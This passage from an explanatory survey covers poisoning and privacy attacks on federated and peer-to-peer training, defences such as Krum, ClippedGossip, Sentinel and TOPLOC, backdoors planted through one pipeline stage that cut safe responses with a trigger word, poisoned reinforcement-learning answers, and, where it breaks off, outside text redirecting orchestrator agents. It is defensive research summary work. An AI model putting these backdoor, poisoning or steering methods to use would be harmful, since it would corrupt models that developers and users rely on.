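Shared training is harder to protect than a vote among coordinators. Honest coordinators voting on an instruction should all have received the same message, so they can often expose a lie by comparing what they received. In shared training, honest workers train on different data and send different updates, so a poisoned update, which an attacker has falsified to damage the model, can look like normal variation. Researchers have tested defences for training with a central server and for training among peers.

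### One round with a server and one without

In a round of federated learning, client *i* of *n* computes a gradient *g*ᵢ on its own data and returns an updated copy of the server's model *w*:

*w*ᵢ = *w* − *η* × *g*ᵢ

If all clients count equally, the server starts the next round from the plain average:

*w*(new) = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

In peer-to-peer learning, also called gossip learning, each participant keeps its own model *x*ᵢ. It trains this model on its own data, which gives *y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *η* × *g*ᵢ, then sends *y*ᵢ to its neighbours and receives theirs. It now has *m* models, including its own, and averages them:

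*x*ᵢ(new) = (sum of the *m* models) / *m*

An update spreads over several rounds, as neighbours pass on models that contain it. The participants' models differ during training but gradually converge.

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, compared what an attacker can do in each position.

| Attacker's position | Can see | Can change |
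|---|---|---|
| Federated server | Every client's update | Every client's model, completely, in one round |
| Federated client | Only the combined model | One update per round, which makes up 1/*n* of the average |
| Gossip neighbour | Each neighbour's update | A different update for each neighbour, which makes up 1/*m* of that neighbour's average |

In a network of 36 participants with four neighbours each, a hostile neighbour contributes a fifth of its victim's average, while a hostile client of a server with 36 clients contributes a thirty-sixth of the server's average. These fractions limit the damage only if the size of each update is also limited, and plain averaging does not limit it.

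### Averages, medians and Krum

Suppose ten workers each report how far one of the model's weights should move. Nine honest workers send 1 and an attacker sends −19. The mean is (9 − 19) / 10 = −1, so the weight moves the wrong way. The median, the middle of the values when they are in order, is still 1.

An attacker who knows the other values can produce any mean. To make the mean of *n* values equal *u*, the attacker sends *n* × *u* minus the sum of the others. With ten values, a target mean of −1 and the other nine values summing to 9, the attacker sends 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works for any fixed weighting of the updates that gives the attacker some weight. Robust aggregation rules, such as the median, limit the effect of false updates.

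Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which selects the whole update of one worker. If up to *f* of the *n* workers may be dishonest, the server gives each update *V*ᵢ a score:

*s*(*i*) = the sum of ‖*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ‖² over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates *V*ⱼ closest to *V*ᵢ

The server then uses the update with the lowest score. Suppose five workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −19, and the server allows for one attacker. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two closest other updates. The update 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, while −19 scores about 792.

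The score ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise cooperate. One would send an extreme value that drags the average of all the updates far away. The other would send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to all the updates.

Krum's guarantee requires more than 2*f* + 2 workers, where *f* is the number of attackers, so ten workers can include up to three attackers. It also assumes that the server is reliable, that honest workers draw their data from the same source and that their updates are close to the true gradient. The last assumption is severe, because with three attackers among ten workers, the proof's formula requires an honest update's typical error to be less than about a ninth of the gradient's length. Workers can reduce their error by using more data in each step, but that takes more computing.

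*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analysed a slight variation of Krum that works as long as fewer than half the workers are attackers. With one attacker among ten workers, its squared error is at most 6.75 times the average squared spread of the honest updates. The limit rises to 18 times with four attackers.

### Attacks that look like honest variation

An attacker can also keep each change small. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) gives an example in which 24 of 50 workers are dishonest. The attackers need two more workers for a majority, so they look for a value that at least two honest workers will probably exceed. If the honest values follow a bell curve, a value 1.75 standard deviations above the mean is usually low enough. All 24 attackers send it, and it becomes the median. They can estimate the mean and the spread from their own data alone.

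The same method can defeat Krum, because a model has many weights and every honest update differs from the mean in most of them. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of *d* weights, with standard deviation *σ*. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2*dσ*². If a poisoned update differs from the mean by *zσ* in every weight, its squared distance from each honest update is about (1 + *z*²)*dσ*². When *z* is less than 1, the poisoned update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum is likely to select it.

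The attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50 per cent when 20 per cent of the workers were corrupt. Baruch and colleagues also used it to plant backdoors, which make a model give the attacker's chosen answer to certain inputs, without hurting its accuracy on other inputs. An owner who checks only the model's accuracy would miss such a backdoor.

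Attackers can sometimes reverse the direction of an update with extreme values, even when the system takes the median. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. The attack works because the honest workers' values differ in sign, which becomes more likely late in training, when gradients are often small compared with their noise.

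### Honest workers with different data

Hospitals that treat different patients will send different updates even if all of them are honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, illustrate the problem this causes with an odd number of workers whose values are split almost evenly between −1 and 1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return −1 or 1, and so ignore almost half the workers.

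They then trained models to recognise handwritten digits. In one experiment there were 20 honest workers with different data, and some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of 25 workers were attackers who all copied the update of one honest worker. A server can't filter out such an attack by inspecting the updates, because each copy is a genuine update. The accuracies were:

| Rule | No attackers, some digits rare | Five of 25 workers copying an honest one |
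|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median of each weight | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

Krum and the median did worse than no defence in both experiments. When the workers had similar data, the copying attack did little harm, and Krum still reached 90.4 per cent. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the result from a starting estimate, did about as well as averaging.

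Karimireddy and colleagues propose dividing the workers into random groups, averaging the updates within each group and applying the robust rule to the averages. This makes the rule's inputs more alike, but it can increase the share that attackers influence. If two of 20 workers are hostile and each group has two members, the attackers can corrupt up to two of the ten averages, raising their share from 10 to 20 per cent. The researchers also prove that when honest workers' data differs, it may be impossible to reach the exact best model while defending against attackers.

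### When most of a node's neighbours are hostile

In gossip learning, each participant has to apply its defence to the few updates it receives. Suppose 10 per cent of the participants are hostile and every node has five randomly chosen neighbours. The chance that at least three of the five are hostile is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

About 0.9 per cent of nodes therefore face a hostile majority among their neighbours, even though honest participants outnumber attackers nine to one across the network. Taking the median of the neighbours' values does not protect these nodes. They may also pass the damage on, because their honest neighbours receive the corrupted models as ordinary updates.

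With 15 random neighbours per node, the share of nodes facing a hostile majority falls to about 0.003 per cent, but each node has to send three times as many messages. Both figures assume that attackers can't choose their neighbours. If they can, they may surround a particular victim.

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, adapted clipping to this setting. Each node measures how far every neighbour's model is from its own and shortens any difference longer than a limit *τ*. With *W*ᵢⱼ as the weight that node *i* gives to node *j*, and weights that add up to 1:

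*x*ᵢ(new) = the sum over *j* of *W*ᵢⱼ × (*x*ᵢ + clip(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ))

Suppose a node and two honest neighbours each hold the value 1, three hostile neighbours each send −19, and all six models have equal weight. Plain averaging gives −9. If *τ* is 0.5, the node counts each hostile value as 0.5, so the result is (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.75. The attackers can shift the node's model again in the next round, so the node also needs honest neighbours to shift it back.

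The guarantee that He and colleagues prove therefore depends on the weight of the hostile links around each honest node and on how well the honest nodes are connected to each other, rather than directly on the overall percentage of hostile participants. It can hold even if some nodes have mostly hostile neighbours.

Poor connections can make it impossible to find the true average. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, have only one link between them, and an attacker has a link to each. Everyone in A holds 0, and A receives a 0 over one of its outside links and a 1 over the other. The true average is 0 if the attacker sent the 1, but 0.5 if the attacker sent the 0, because everyone in B then holds 1. A can't distinguish the two cases, so any method must be wrong in at least one of them, even with only one attacker. To improve connections, He and colleagues recommend adding random links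 between distant parts of a network.

One experiment trained two groups of nodes without any attacker, giving one group the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. Three earlier defences reached only 50 per cent accuracy because each group discarded the other's updates as outliers. ClippedGossip was nearly as accurate as ordinary averaging. It also did best in tests with two attackers and nine or ten honest nodes.

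Choosing *τ* is difficult. If it is too large, attackers have more influence, and if it is too small, honest nodes can hardly learn from each other. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) criticises the original theory for setting this very sensitive limit with an "oracle" rule, which relies on knowledge a real node would lack, and offers a rule that nodes can compute. The original paper by He and colleagues had also given a practical rule, which chose slightly smaller limits than their theory requires, and reported that it did well in all their experiments.

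### Whether peers are safer than a server

Pasquini and colleagues tested the claim that removing the server improves privacy. They trained ResNet20, a small image-recognition network, on three standard image datasets with and without a server, keeping the users and the division of data the same. Most tests had 32 to 36 users, and some had up to 128. They averaged their main results over 16 runs, each with a different, randomly chosen attacker.

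In the main test, the attacker followed the training rules but tried to guess whether a particular image was in another user's data. The guesses were more accurate in gossip learning than in federated learning until the users' models converged. A neighbour's model reveals more because it depends mostly on that neighbour's own data and the data of others nearby. In a chain of users, for example, the fifth user's update had only 1/54 of its original strength when it reached the first. More neighbours would spread the updates more evenly but also let each attacker see more individual models.

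An attacker connected to all of a victim's neighbours can subtract the neighbours' contributions from the victim's model to isolate the victim's gradient, then reconstruct training images from it. Pasquini and colleagues obtained reconstructions as good as those a server could produce in federated learning.

They also tested attackers who sent false updates. In the echo attack, the attacker extracts a victim's contribution from its update and sends it back, which makes the victim's model fit the victim's private data too closely. The victim's generalisation error, the difference between accuracy on training data and on new data, was on average about ten times that of other users. In the state-override attack, the attacker uses the arithmetic behind the −19 example to cancel the other contributions and replace the victim's model. The replacement is exact if the attacker sends last. In a test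 where the attacker had only the previous round's updates, it still determined at least 98.7 per cent of the victim's model.

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that decentralised learning "does not offer any security advantage over federated learning" and gives more people the chance to attack. Cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates could help, but an attacker who controls two nodes might get around it by making the sums the two nodes receive differ only by the victim's update. The researchers argue that gossip learning can match the privacy of federated learning only if every participant connects to every other, which removes its communication advantage.

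ClippedGossip, a defence against poisoning, hampered the state-override attack but tended to make private data easier to infer. It reduces what a node learns from others, so the node's model depends more on its own data.

These experiments support the conclusion about privacy better than a broader conclusion about security. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker could use state override to plant a backdoor or ruin a model, but they mainly measured privacy leaks. They did not test resilience to server failure, which is one of the main reasons to remove the server. Their strongest attacks need an attacker with many connections, and they accept that users who know whom to trust could form safer networks.

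The better arrangement also depends on who is likely to be hostile. Suppose a server and every peer each have a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. A participant with four neighbours then has an 18.5 per cent chance of having at least one hostile neighbour (1 − 0.95⁴). But a compromised server can replace everyone's model at once, while a compromised peer has direct access only to its neighbours. Hospitals that could agree on a well-protected server might therefore prefer federated learning. Gossip could be a reasonable choice for hospitals that trust one another more than they would trust any server operator.

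### The defenders' reply

*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) disputes the findings. It proves that privacy loss in decentralised learning is no greater than in centralised federated learning when participants use certain distributed optimisation methods. In these methods, each participant solves its own part of the problem, and neighbours' models must eventually agree. In the paper's experiments, decentralised learning leaked a similar amount to centralised learning with simple models and less with deep neural networks. *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024), which combines theoretical limits with simulated attacks, also found that decentralised learning generally leaked less in practical scenarios.

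Both sides could be right, because they studied different systems. Pasquini and colleagues tested the common method of averaging neighbours' models, while *Provable Privacy Advantages* uses a different way of exchanging information. It also considers eavesdroppers and participants who follow the rules while trying to learn private data, so its result does not address the echo or state-override attacks. The paper does show that the claim of no advantage does not hold for every form of peer-to-peer learning.

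### Newer defences for peers

Several groups have since tried to make gossip more robust. *Robust Distributed Estimation* (2025) describes how nodes that exchange information only with their neighbours can compute a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values. As the exchange continues, the share of corrupted values the method can tolerate approaches that of an exact trimmed mean. This guarantee concerns corrupted data, a narrower problem than participants who lie at every step. Bouhaddi and Adi's *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies groups of attackers who support each other's false updates. The proposed defence rates how far to trust each peer and tries to repair damage afterwards, and the paper reports significant improvements in simulations.

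Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImprovDML* that clipping can produce a model outside the range that averaging honest models could give. Their method keeps the result within this range, but this is guaranteed only if less than 1/(*d* + 1) of a node's neighbours are hostile, where *d* is the number of weights in the model. With two weights, a node with one hostile neighbour needs at least four neighbours in total. With 225,000 weights, the size of a small network that Pasquini and colleagues also tested, it would need more than 225,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use for neural networks, even if the method does well in simulations.

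*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) finds an approximate median through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each weight, the participants report whether their value is at or below a chosen number. If a majority answer yes, the next question uses a lower number, and otherwise a higher one. Twelve questions narrow a range of −20 to 20 to a width of about 0.01. An attacker who lies changes each count by only one, however extreme the value they would like to send.

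Giskard keeps the answers private by dividing the participants into a tree of small committees, whose members hold shares of each answer created with Shamir's method. The committees add random noise to the totals before revealing them. Touat and colleagues prove the protocol secure if fewer than a quarter of the participants are hostile, which is stricter than the one-third limit for agreement. In experiments with up to a million participants, the largest amount of communication for any one participant was almost 1,000 times smaller than with Giskard's closest competitor.

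The guarantee assumes that the attacker chose which participants to corrupt before the protocol began. It doesn't cover an attacker who learns who is on a small committee and then breaks into those members' machines. Giskard also needs a system that certifies participants' cryptographic keys, so somebody still has to prevent one attacker from registering many times. Because it computes a median, it probably has some of the trouble with varied data that Karimireddy and colleagues found.

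### Checking the server instead of removing it

Robust aggregation on a server helps only if the server carries it out as specified. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the server but lets outsiders check its work. Clients publish commitments, which are coded records that hide their updates but prevent anyone from changing them later. The server compares the direction of each client's update with that of the combined updates, excludes those that differ too much and averages the rest. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that it followed these steps on all the committed updates but don't reveal the updates or which ones it excluded.

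A server that secretly dropped a client or swapped the final model could not produce a valid proof. In tests with several kinds of poisoning, the average loss of accuracy was below 4 per cent, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes. The proofs give the owner some of the protection against a dishonest coordinator that decentralisation is meant to provide, without extra coordinators.

The proof shows that the server applied the rule, but a poisoned update that passes the similarity test still enters the model. The server receives every update in readable form, so an intruder who controls it can still try to reconstruct private data. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately did not address that problem. Training also still stops if the server goes offline.

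### From small experiments to large systems

Most of these experiments used small image models and a few dozen participants, with researchers playing the attackers. They are good evidence that a defence can fail, since one successful attack disproves a general claim of safety, but much weaker evidence that it will work in a large system, where attackers can study it and try new attacks. Baruch and colleagues defeated defences with mathematical guarantees by finding attacks that the guarantees' assumptions did not cover.

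The results may be better or worse for larger models. If each weight's error stays the same, an honest update's total error grows with the square root of the number of weights, so Krum's condition becomes harder to meet unless the gradient grows too. Giskard's search has to cover each weight separately, so at twelve questions per weight, a model with a billion weights would need 12 billion counts per round. But a company training a model in its own data centre can give all its workers similar data, which avoids much of the trouble that varied data caused for Krum and the median.

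The simulated attackers are unrealistically strong in some ways and weak in others. Researchers often let them see every honest update, which a real intruder might not manage. But many experiments fix the number of attackers and their connections in advance, whereas an attacker in an open network could add false identities or move closer to a victim. Reports of intrusions into Ray clusters, gateways and workflow engines give little indication of which difference matters more, because none describes an attacker sending false gradients.

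These defences also require workers to send updates that the server or their peers can compare. If a model is too large for one machine and each worker holds different layers, their results cannot be compared, so the owner needs another way to check the work.

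## Experiments on checking work done by untrusted computers

At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes of memory, and training it takes several times more. A powerful gaming GPU has 24 gigabytes. Engineers therefore split large models by layer across several machines. The first machine runs the first few layers and sends the result to the second, which runs the next few, and so on until the last produces the output. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism, and each group of layers is a stage. It lets people pool modest GPUs to train or run a model that no single one could hold, but every machine relies on the ones before it.

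Each stage sends the next one a long list of numbers called activations, which represent the text the model is processing. During training, gradients also travel back along the pipeline, and each stage uses them to adjust its weights.

### Why one false output spoils the rest

In a toy model with four stages, each run on a different machine, every stage doubles the number it receives, so an input of 1 becomes 2, 4, 8 and finally 16. If the second machine sends 10 instead of 4, the third sends 20 and the fourth sends 40. The last two machines did their work correctly, but someone who checked only the fourth machine's output might blame its honest owner. In training, the error also spreads backwards, because the gradients that every stage receives depend on the wrong final output.

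Robust aggregation rules such as Krum can't repair this, because different stages produce numbers with different meanings. Large systems run several copies of each stage, but each copy processes different text. The next stage needs the activations for its own text, so it can't use the median of the activations for eight different texts.

### Sentinel, step by step

In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) propose checking the signals between stages instead. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training. Their system puts trusted machines called verifiers between the stages to check the workers' activations and gradients and pass them on. The verifiers don't run any of the model's layers, so they don't need GPUs.

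For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of past signals. In the main experiments it updated the average for activations at each training step as follows:

average(new) = 0.9 × average(old) + 0.1 × (mean of the workers' latest activations)

One unusual batch barely moves this average, but the average still follows the gradual changes that training causes. In a test where attackers sent old activations, every worker that Sentinel flagged using this average was hostile, compared with only 23 per cent when the researchers used the latest mean alone.

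The verifier then measures how far each worker's signal is from the running average in four ways: the average absolute difference, the distance after rescaling both signals, the share of numbers with opposite signs, and the difference between the two overall distributions. It uses all four because different attacks show up in different ways, and it flags a worker that is an outlier on any of them.

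To decide what counts as an outlier, the verifier looks at recent distances from workers it considers honest. It finds their median and their quartiles, the values below which a quarter and three-quarters of them fall. It flags a distance *D* if:

|*D* − median| ≥ *k* × (upper quartile − lower quartile)

With quartiles of 0.8 and 1.2, a median of 1.0 and the conventional *k* of 1.5, the verifier flags any distance more than 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 from the median. It therefore flags a distance of 1.7 but passes one of 1.5. It also flags a distance of 0.3, which may help against a worker that copies the average instead of doing the work. Sentinel adjusts *k* during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1 per cent.

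Sentinel bans a worker only after five violations, because honest workers sometimes send unusual signals, and it forgives one violation after 100 clean steps in a row. But it bans a worker at once if the distance is 100 times over the limit. A verifier that flags a worker also warns the verifiers further along, so that they don't blame honest workers for errors passed on to them. During the backward pass, the affected stages receive the average gradient instead of the real one, which lets training continue without alerting the attacker.

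### What Sentinel caught and missed

The main experiments trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight workers, two of them hostile. The researchers measured the damage by the model's loss, its prediction error on text it had not trained on. Without an attack, the loss was about 3.82. When hostile workers sent only zeros as activations and nothing checked their work, it rose to 11.76. With Sentinel, it was 3.81, and Sentinel banned all the attackers after an average of 6.5 steps.

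Sentinel did well against nearly all the attacks on activations, but it caught none of the workers that reversed their gradients or flipped the signs of 1 to 30 per cent of the numbers in them. Flipping 1 per cent raised the loss to 3.99, meaning the model gave the correct next piece of text a roughly 16 per cent lower probability. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the attacks Sentinel misses do much less harm than the ones it catches. They also prove, under simplified conditions, that the harm from undetected workers is limited in proportion to the threshold. This is reassuring for an owner who fears sabotage, though a model with a loss of 3.99 is still noticeably worse.

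The results were weaker for larger models. In the test of the largest, which used 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, Sentinel found only 69 per cent of the hostile workers, though 95 per cent of those it flagged were hostile. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 79.6 out of 100. The model's loss was still close to that of a run without attacks, at 3.71 against 3.67. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, Sentinel missed every worker that added random noise to its activations. When the attackers sent old activations instead, it detected them all, but more than half the workers it flagged were honest. The researchers had not retuned Sentinel for this model.

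Knowing how Sentinel works did not help attackers in the only test of this. They kept their own running average and drifted slowly away from it, and Sentinel caught them all. Coordination helped attackers more. False alarms increased significantly once more than 60 per cent of the hostile workers acted together, but in most tests only a quarter were active at the same time.

### Who has to be honest

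Sentinel works only if honest machines run the first and last layers and all workers are honest during a warm-up period, which was the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps in the main experiments. After that, fewer than half the workers at each stage can be hostile. The experiments guaranteed this by fixing the number of attackers per stage, which an open network can't do.

If each worker has a 25 per cent chance of being hostile, a stage with eight workers has about an 11 per cent chance of lacking an honest majority, because at least four are hostile. Across 14 stages open to strangers, the chance that at least one lacks an honest majority is 82 per cent. With 40 workers per stage, that chance falls to about 0.8 per cent, provided that attackers can't choose their stage. A network therefore needs many workers at each stage as well as an honest majority overall.

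The verifiers are an obvious target, because an attacker who controls one could alter the signals that pass through it, ban honest workers and protect hostile ones. In a test on SWARM, a system for training across unreliable machines, 32 machines that already routed the traffic also acted as verifiers. Taking over one of them would expose only part of the traffic. But Dolatabadi and colleagues describe these machines as centrally controlled by the network's coordinator, so one stolen administrator password might give an attacker control of all 32. The researchers leave verification by volunteers to future work.

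Sentinel therefore shifts the need for trust from the GPU workers to a few dozen ordinary processors. This works well for a company that wants to train on strangers' GPUs, because it only has to protect those processors, which rent for about 15 cents an hour each, compared with $1.21 for a GPU worker. Sentinel is much less useful to a group that wants no central operator.

Sentinel also looks for attacks that disrupt training, but an attacker may prefer to plant a backdoor without disrupting anything, and Sentinel's developers list backdoors among the threats they have not addressed. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor planted while a language model was receiving further training, by an attacker who controlled a single middle stage of the model and none of the data. Adding a trigger word to a prompt cut the share of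 responses that met the model's safety standards from 80 to 6 per cent. The backdoor still worked in 60 per cent of cases after the researchers gave the finished model more safety training.

### Doing the work twice

The most direct check is to give every task to two machines and compare the results. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculated that this method catches every attack but halves the speed, since half the machines only repeat the others' work. They did not measure this. The method also fails if the same attacker runs both machines.

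Computers that are working correctly can still get different results from the same calculation, because they round numbers as they go and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. The order can vary with the GPU model and how busy the GPU is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the language model always chose the most likely next token, or piece of text.

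Some systems repeat the work only when somebody objects. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain how this works in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of links between AI and blockchains. A worker leaves a deposit and publishes a result, which others have a limited time to dispute. If someone does, a referee asks both sides for the state of the calculation at its midpoint. If their answers match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps. The referee then repeats that step and punishes whoever got it wrong.

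This takes much less computation than doing everything twice, but somebody honest still has to repeat the work to notice an error, and users can't fully rely on a result until the deadline has passed. Rounding is a problem here too. The Verde system makes every machine add numbers in the same order, while the TAO system accepts small differences within limits based on measurements of real hardware.

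### Spot checks and fingerprints

A checker can also re-run a random sample of the work. If a worker falsifies one answer in ten and the checker re-runs one in twenty, each answer has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the worker. After 1,000 answers, the chance of having caught the worker is 99.3 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). Spot checks are therefore effective against a provider that cheats routinely to save money, but a worker who falsifies a single important answer escapes 95 per cent of the time. Spot checks are also poorly suited to training, where some attacks do serious damage within a few steps.

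A model generates an answer one token at a time, but a checker who already has the answer can process all the tokens together, which is often three to five times faster. Because models usually choose each token partly at random, Karvonen and colleagues' method has the provider and the checker start their random number generators from the same seed. They then choose the same token more than 98 per cent of the time, and the checker measures how serious the disagreements are. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between an honest provider and one that had compressed the model's weights to four bits each to save money.

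Some checks use fingerprints, which are compact records of values computed inside the model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens, since large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. It encodes them in a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes, whereas storing all the last layer's activations for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The checker runs the same text through the model and compares its own values with the recorded ones.

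In tests across different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches among the 128 values. Secretly changing the instructions given to the model, for example to make it praise tacos, produced at least 67. With a limit of 38 mismatches, TOPLOC made no errors in these tests and detected every case where the provider had used a different model. Its developers work at Prime Intellect, which used TOPLOC in a training run called INTELLECT-2.

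However, TOPLOC does not show which model chose the words. A provider can generate an answer with a small, cheap model and then run that answer once through the large model to get a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and say that slight changes to a model's weights or prompt are also hard to detect. The shared seed makes it much harder to substitute a small model, because that model would have to choose almost exactly the same tokens as the large one.

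Both methods need a checker with the model's weights and a capable GPU. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to remove that requirement. The provider publishes a short code that commits it to all its intermediate results, and the user asks for proofs about selected layers. For a Llama 2 model, this added 0.97 per cent to the provider's time, and the user's checks took 0.12 per cent as long as running the model. The user doesn't need a GPU, but a trusted party has to set up the system and keep a secret. Anyone who learned that secret could probably forge proofs.

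### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors have a protected area that keeps the machine's owner from reading or changing the program inside it. The chip signs the result with its own key, so a user can check which program ran. Allen and colleagues call this highly efficient, but consider it suitable only where users can make certain assumptions about whoever operates the machine. A volunteer who has the chip at home has plenty of time to tamper with it. If a network relies on one manufacturer's chips, a flaw in them could also affect every machine, however many owners the network has.

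A cryptographic proof requires no trust in the hardware or its owner, but takes far more computation. For each token that a 13-billion-parameter model produces, the zkLLM system needs 986 seconds for one part of the process and 803 for another. Ong and colleagues calculate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and 18 to check, while Karvonen and colleagues attribute both figures to the provider. Either way, the method is impractical for ordinary use. Newer systems are faster, but Allen and colleagues still describe them as early-stage. Many also round the model's numbers, so the output they prove can differ slightly from the ordinary model's.

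| Method | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work twice | Half the machines | One attacker may run both copies |
| Sentinel | Verifiers without GPUs | Misses attacks that look normal, and the verifiers must be honest |
| Spot checks | Depends on the share checked | A single false answer usually gets through |
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token, plus the checker's run | Does not show which model wrote the text |
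| Trusted hardware | Low | Users must trust the chip and its operator |
| Cryptographic proofs | Weeks for one long answer with zkLLM | Too slow |

### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Machines can share this work over the internet without sending much data, because they only need to exchange the text of their answers. Each machine scores the answers it receives and updates its own copy of the model.

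Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed that a participant can poison the other models by sending correct answers with something added. They studied a widely used method called GRPO, which gives each answer a score relative to other answers to the same question:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If three of twelve answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer scores 1.73, which is the number of standard deviations its reward is above the average. Training makes every token in a correct answer more likely. The reward usually depends only on the format and the final result, so if an attacker puts "All hail to the thief" in front of a correct calculation, the model learns the phrase along with the calculation.

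In the main experiments, four machines, one of them hostile, trained small models with 1.5 billion parameters. Within about 40 rounds, almost all the honest models' answers contained the attacker's phrase. A second attack taught them that 2 + 2 = 5, and succeeded around 90 per cent of the time. In a third, more than half the programs the honest models wrote loaded a software library that the attacker might own and could later fill with malicious code. The fourth attack more than doubled the length of the answers, which would make the finished model more expensive to run.

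The attacks' success depended partly on how the work was divided. When all the machines answered the same questions, the phrase attack failed if the share of hostile machines was very low. When each machine chose its own questions and supplied all the answers to them, the arithmetic attack remained almost as effective with fewer attackers. An attacker who supplies all the answers to a question can also manipulate the scores. If all twelve answers earn the same reward, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the attacker makes six of them gibberish, the other six, which are poisoned, score 1 each. A network can reduce this power by having several machines answer each question.

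Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, each machine checks that every token in an answer is among its own model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The check stopped the phrase and the malicious library, but not the false arithmetic, since "5" is a fairly likely token after "2 + 2 =". It also works only if all the machines have the same model.

In the second defence, a separate language model judges each answer. This defence stopped the same two attacks, and the honest models unlearned the false arithmetic after about 50 rounds. In a separate test, the judge accepted fewer than 4 per cent of the poisoned answers but rejected a quarter of the good ones. A larger judge accepted almost all the good answers but also 37 per cent of those containing the phrase, possibly because it gave more weight to the mathematics than to irrelevant text. Neither defence stopped the overlong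 answers, which were correct and came from the trained model itself. The attackers did not try to fool the judge, so the results probably overstate its effectiveness.

### What the signals reveal about a prompt

People who run a model on a shared network also have to consider who can read their prompts. Encrypting the connections keeps outsiders from reading the activations, but each volunteer has to decrypt them to run the next layers.

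A volunteer who receives a model's activations can often work out the text behind them if the model is public. In most language models, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The volunteer can therefore run every possible first token through the earlier layers, keep the one whose activations match most closely, then do the same for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt takes at most 5 million trials, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take 100,000⁵⁰. This assumes that the volunteer has the exact weights of the earlier layers and that little noise has been added to the activations. Keeping the first layers on the user's own computer therefore probably offers little protection by itself.

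Checking the work can expose the prompt to more people, because a machine that repeats a task, performs a spot check or verifies a TOPLOC fingerprint needs the same input as the original worker. Baser and colleagues argue that TOPLOC violates users' privacy in a different way, by exposing the model's internal state. But the 128 recorded values reveal far less than the full activations, and the checker already has the prompt.

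A cryptographic proof can hide the prompt from the checker, but the provider that runs the model still reads it. Trusted hardware can also hide it from the machine's owner. For a confidential prompt, the practical choices are therefore to trust a chip manufacturer, trust the people who run the machines, or use a model small enough to run at home.

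## Experiments on AI agents that direct other agents

An orchestrator agent decides which agent should act next, often after reading text written by strangers. These decisions rarely have one correct answer, so a checker usually can't verify them by repeating the work and comparing results, as it can with a calculation. One agent's accidental mistake can spread through the group, and an attacker can write text that steers the group. An arrangement of agents that catches accidental mistakes well can still be easy to attack.

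### How outside text redirects an orchestrator

Suppose a user asks a group of agents to summarise a web page. The orchestrator makes a plan and sends the web agent to fetch the page. The web agent reports back, and the orchestrator uses the report to decide whether to call the agent that writes summaries or try something else. The group may also include an agent that runs code, because other tasks need one.

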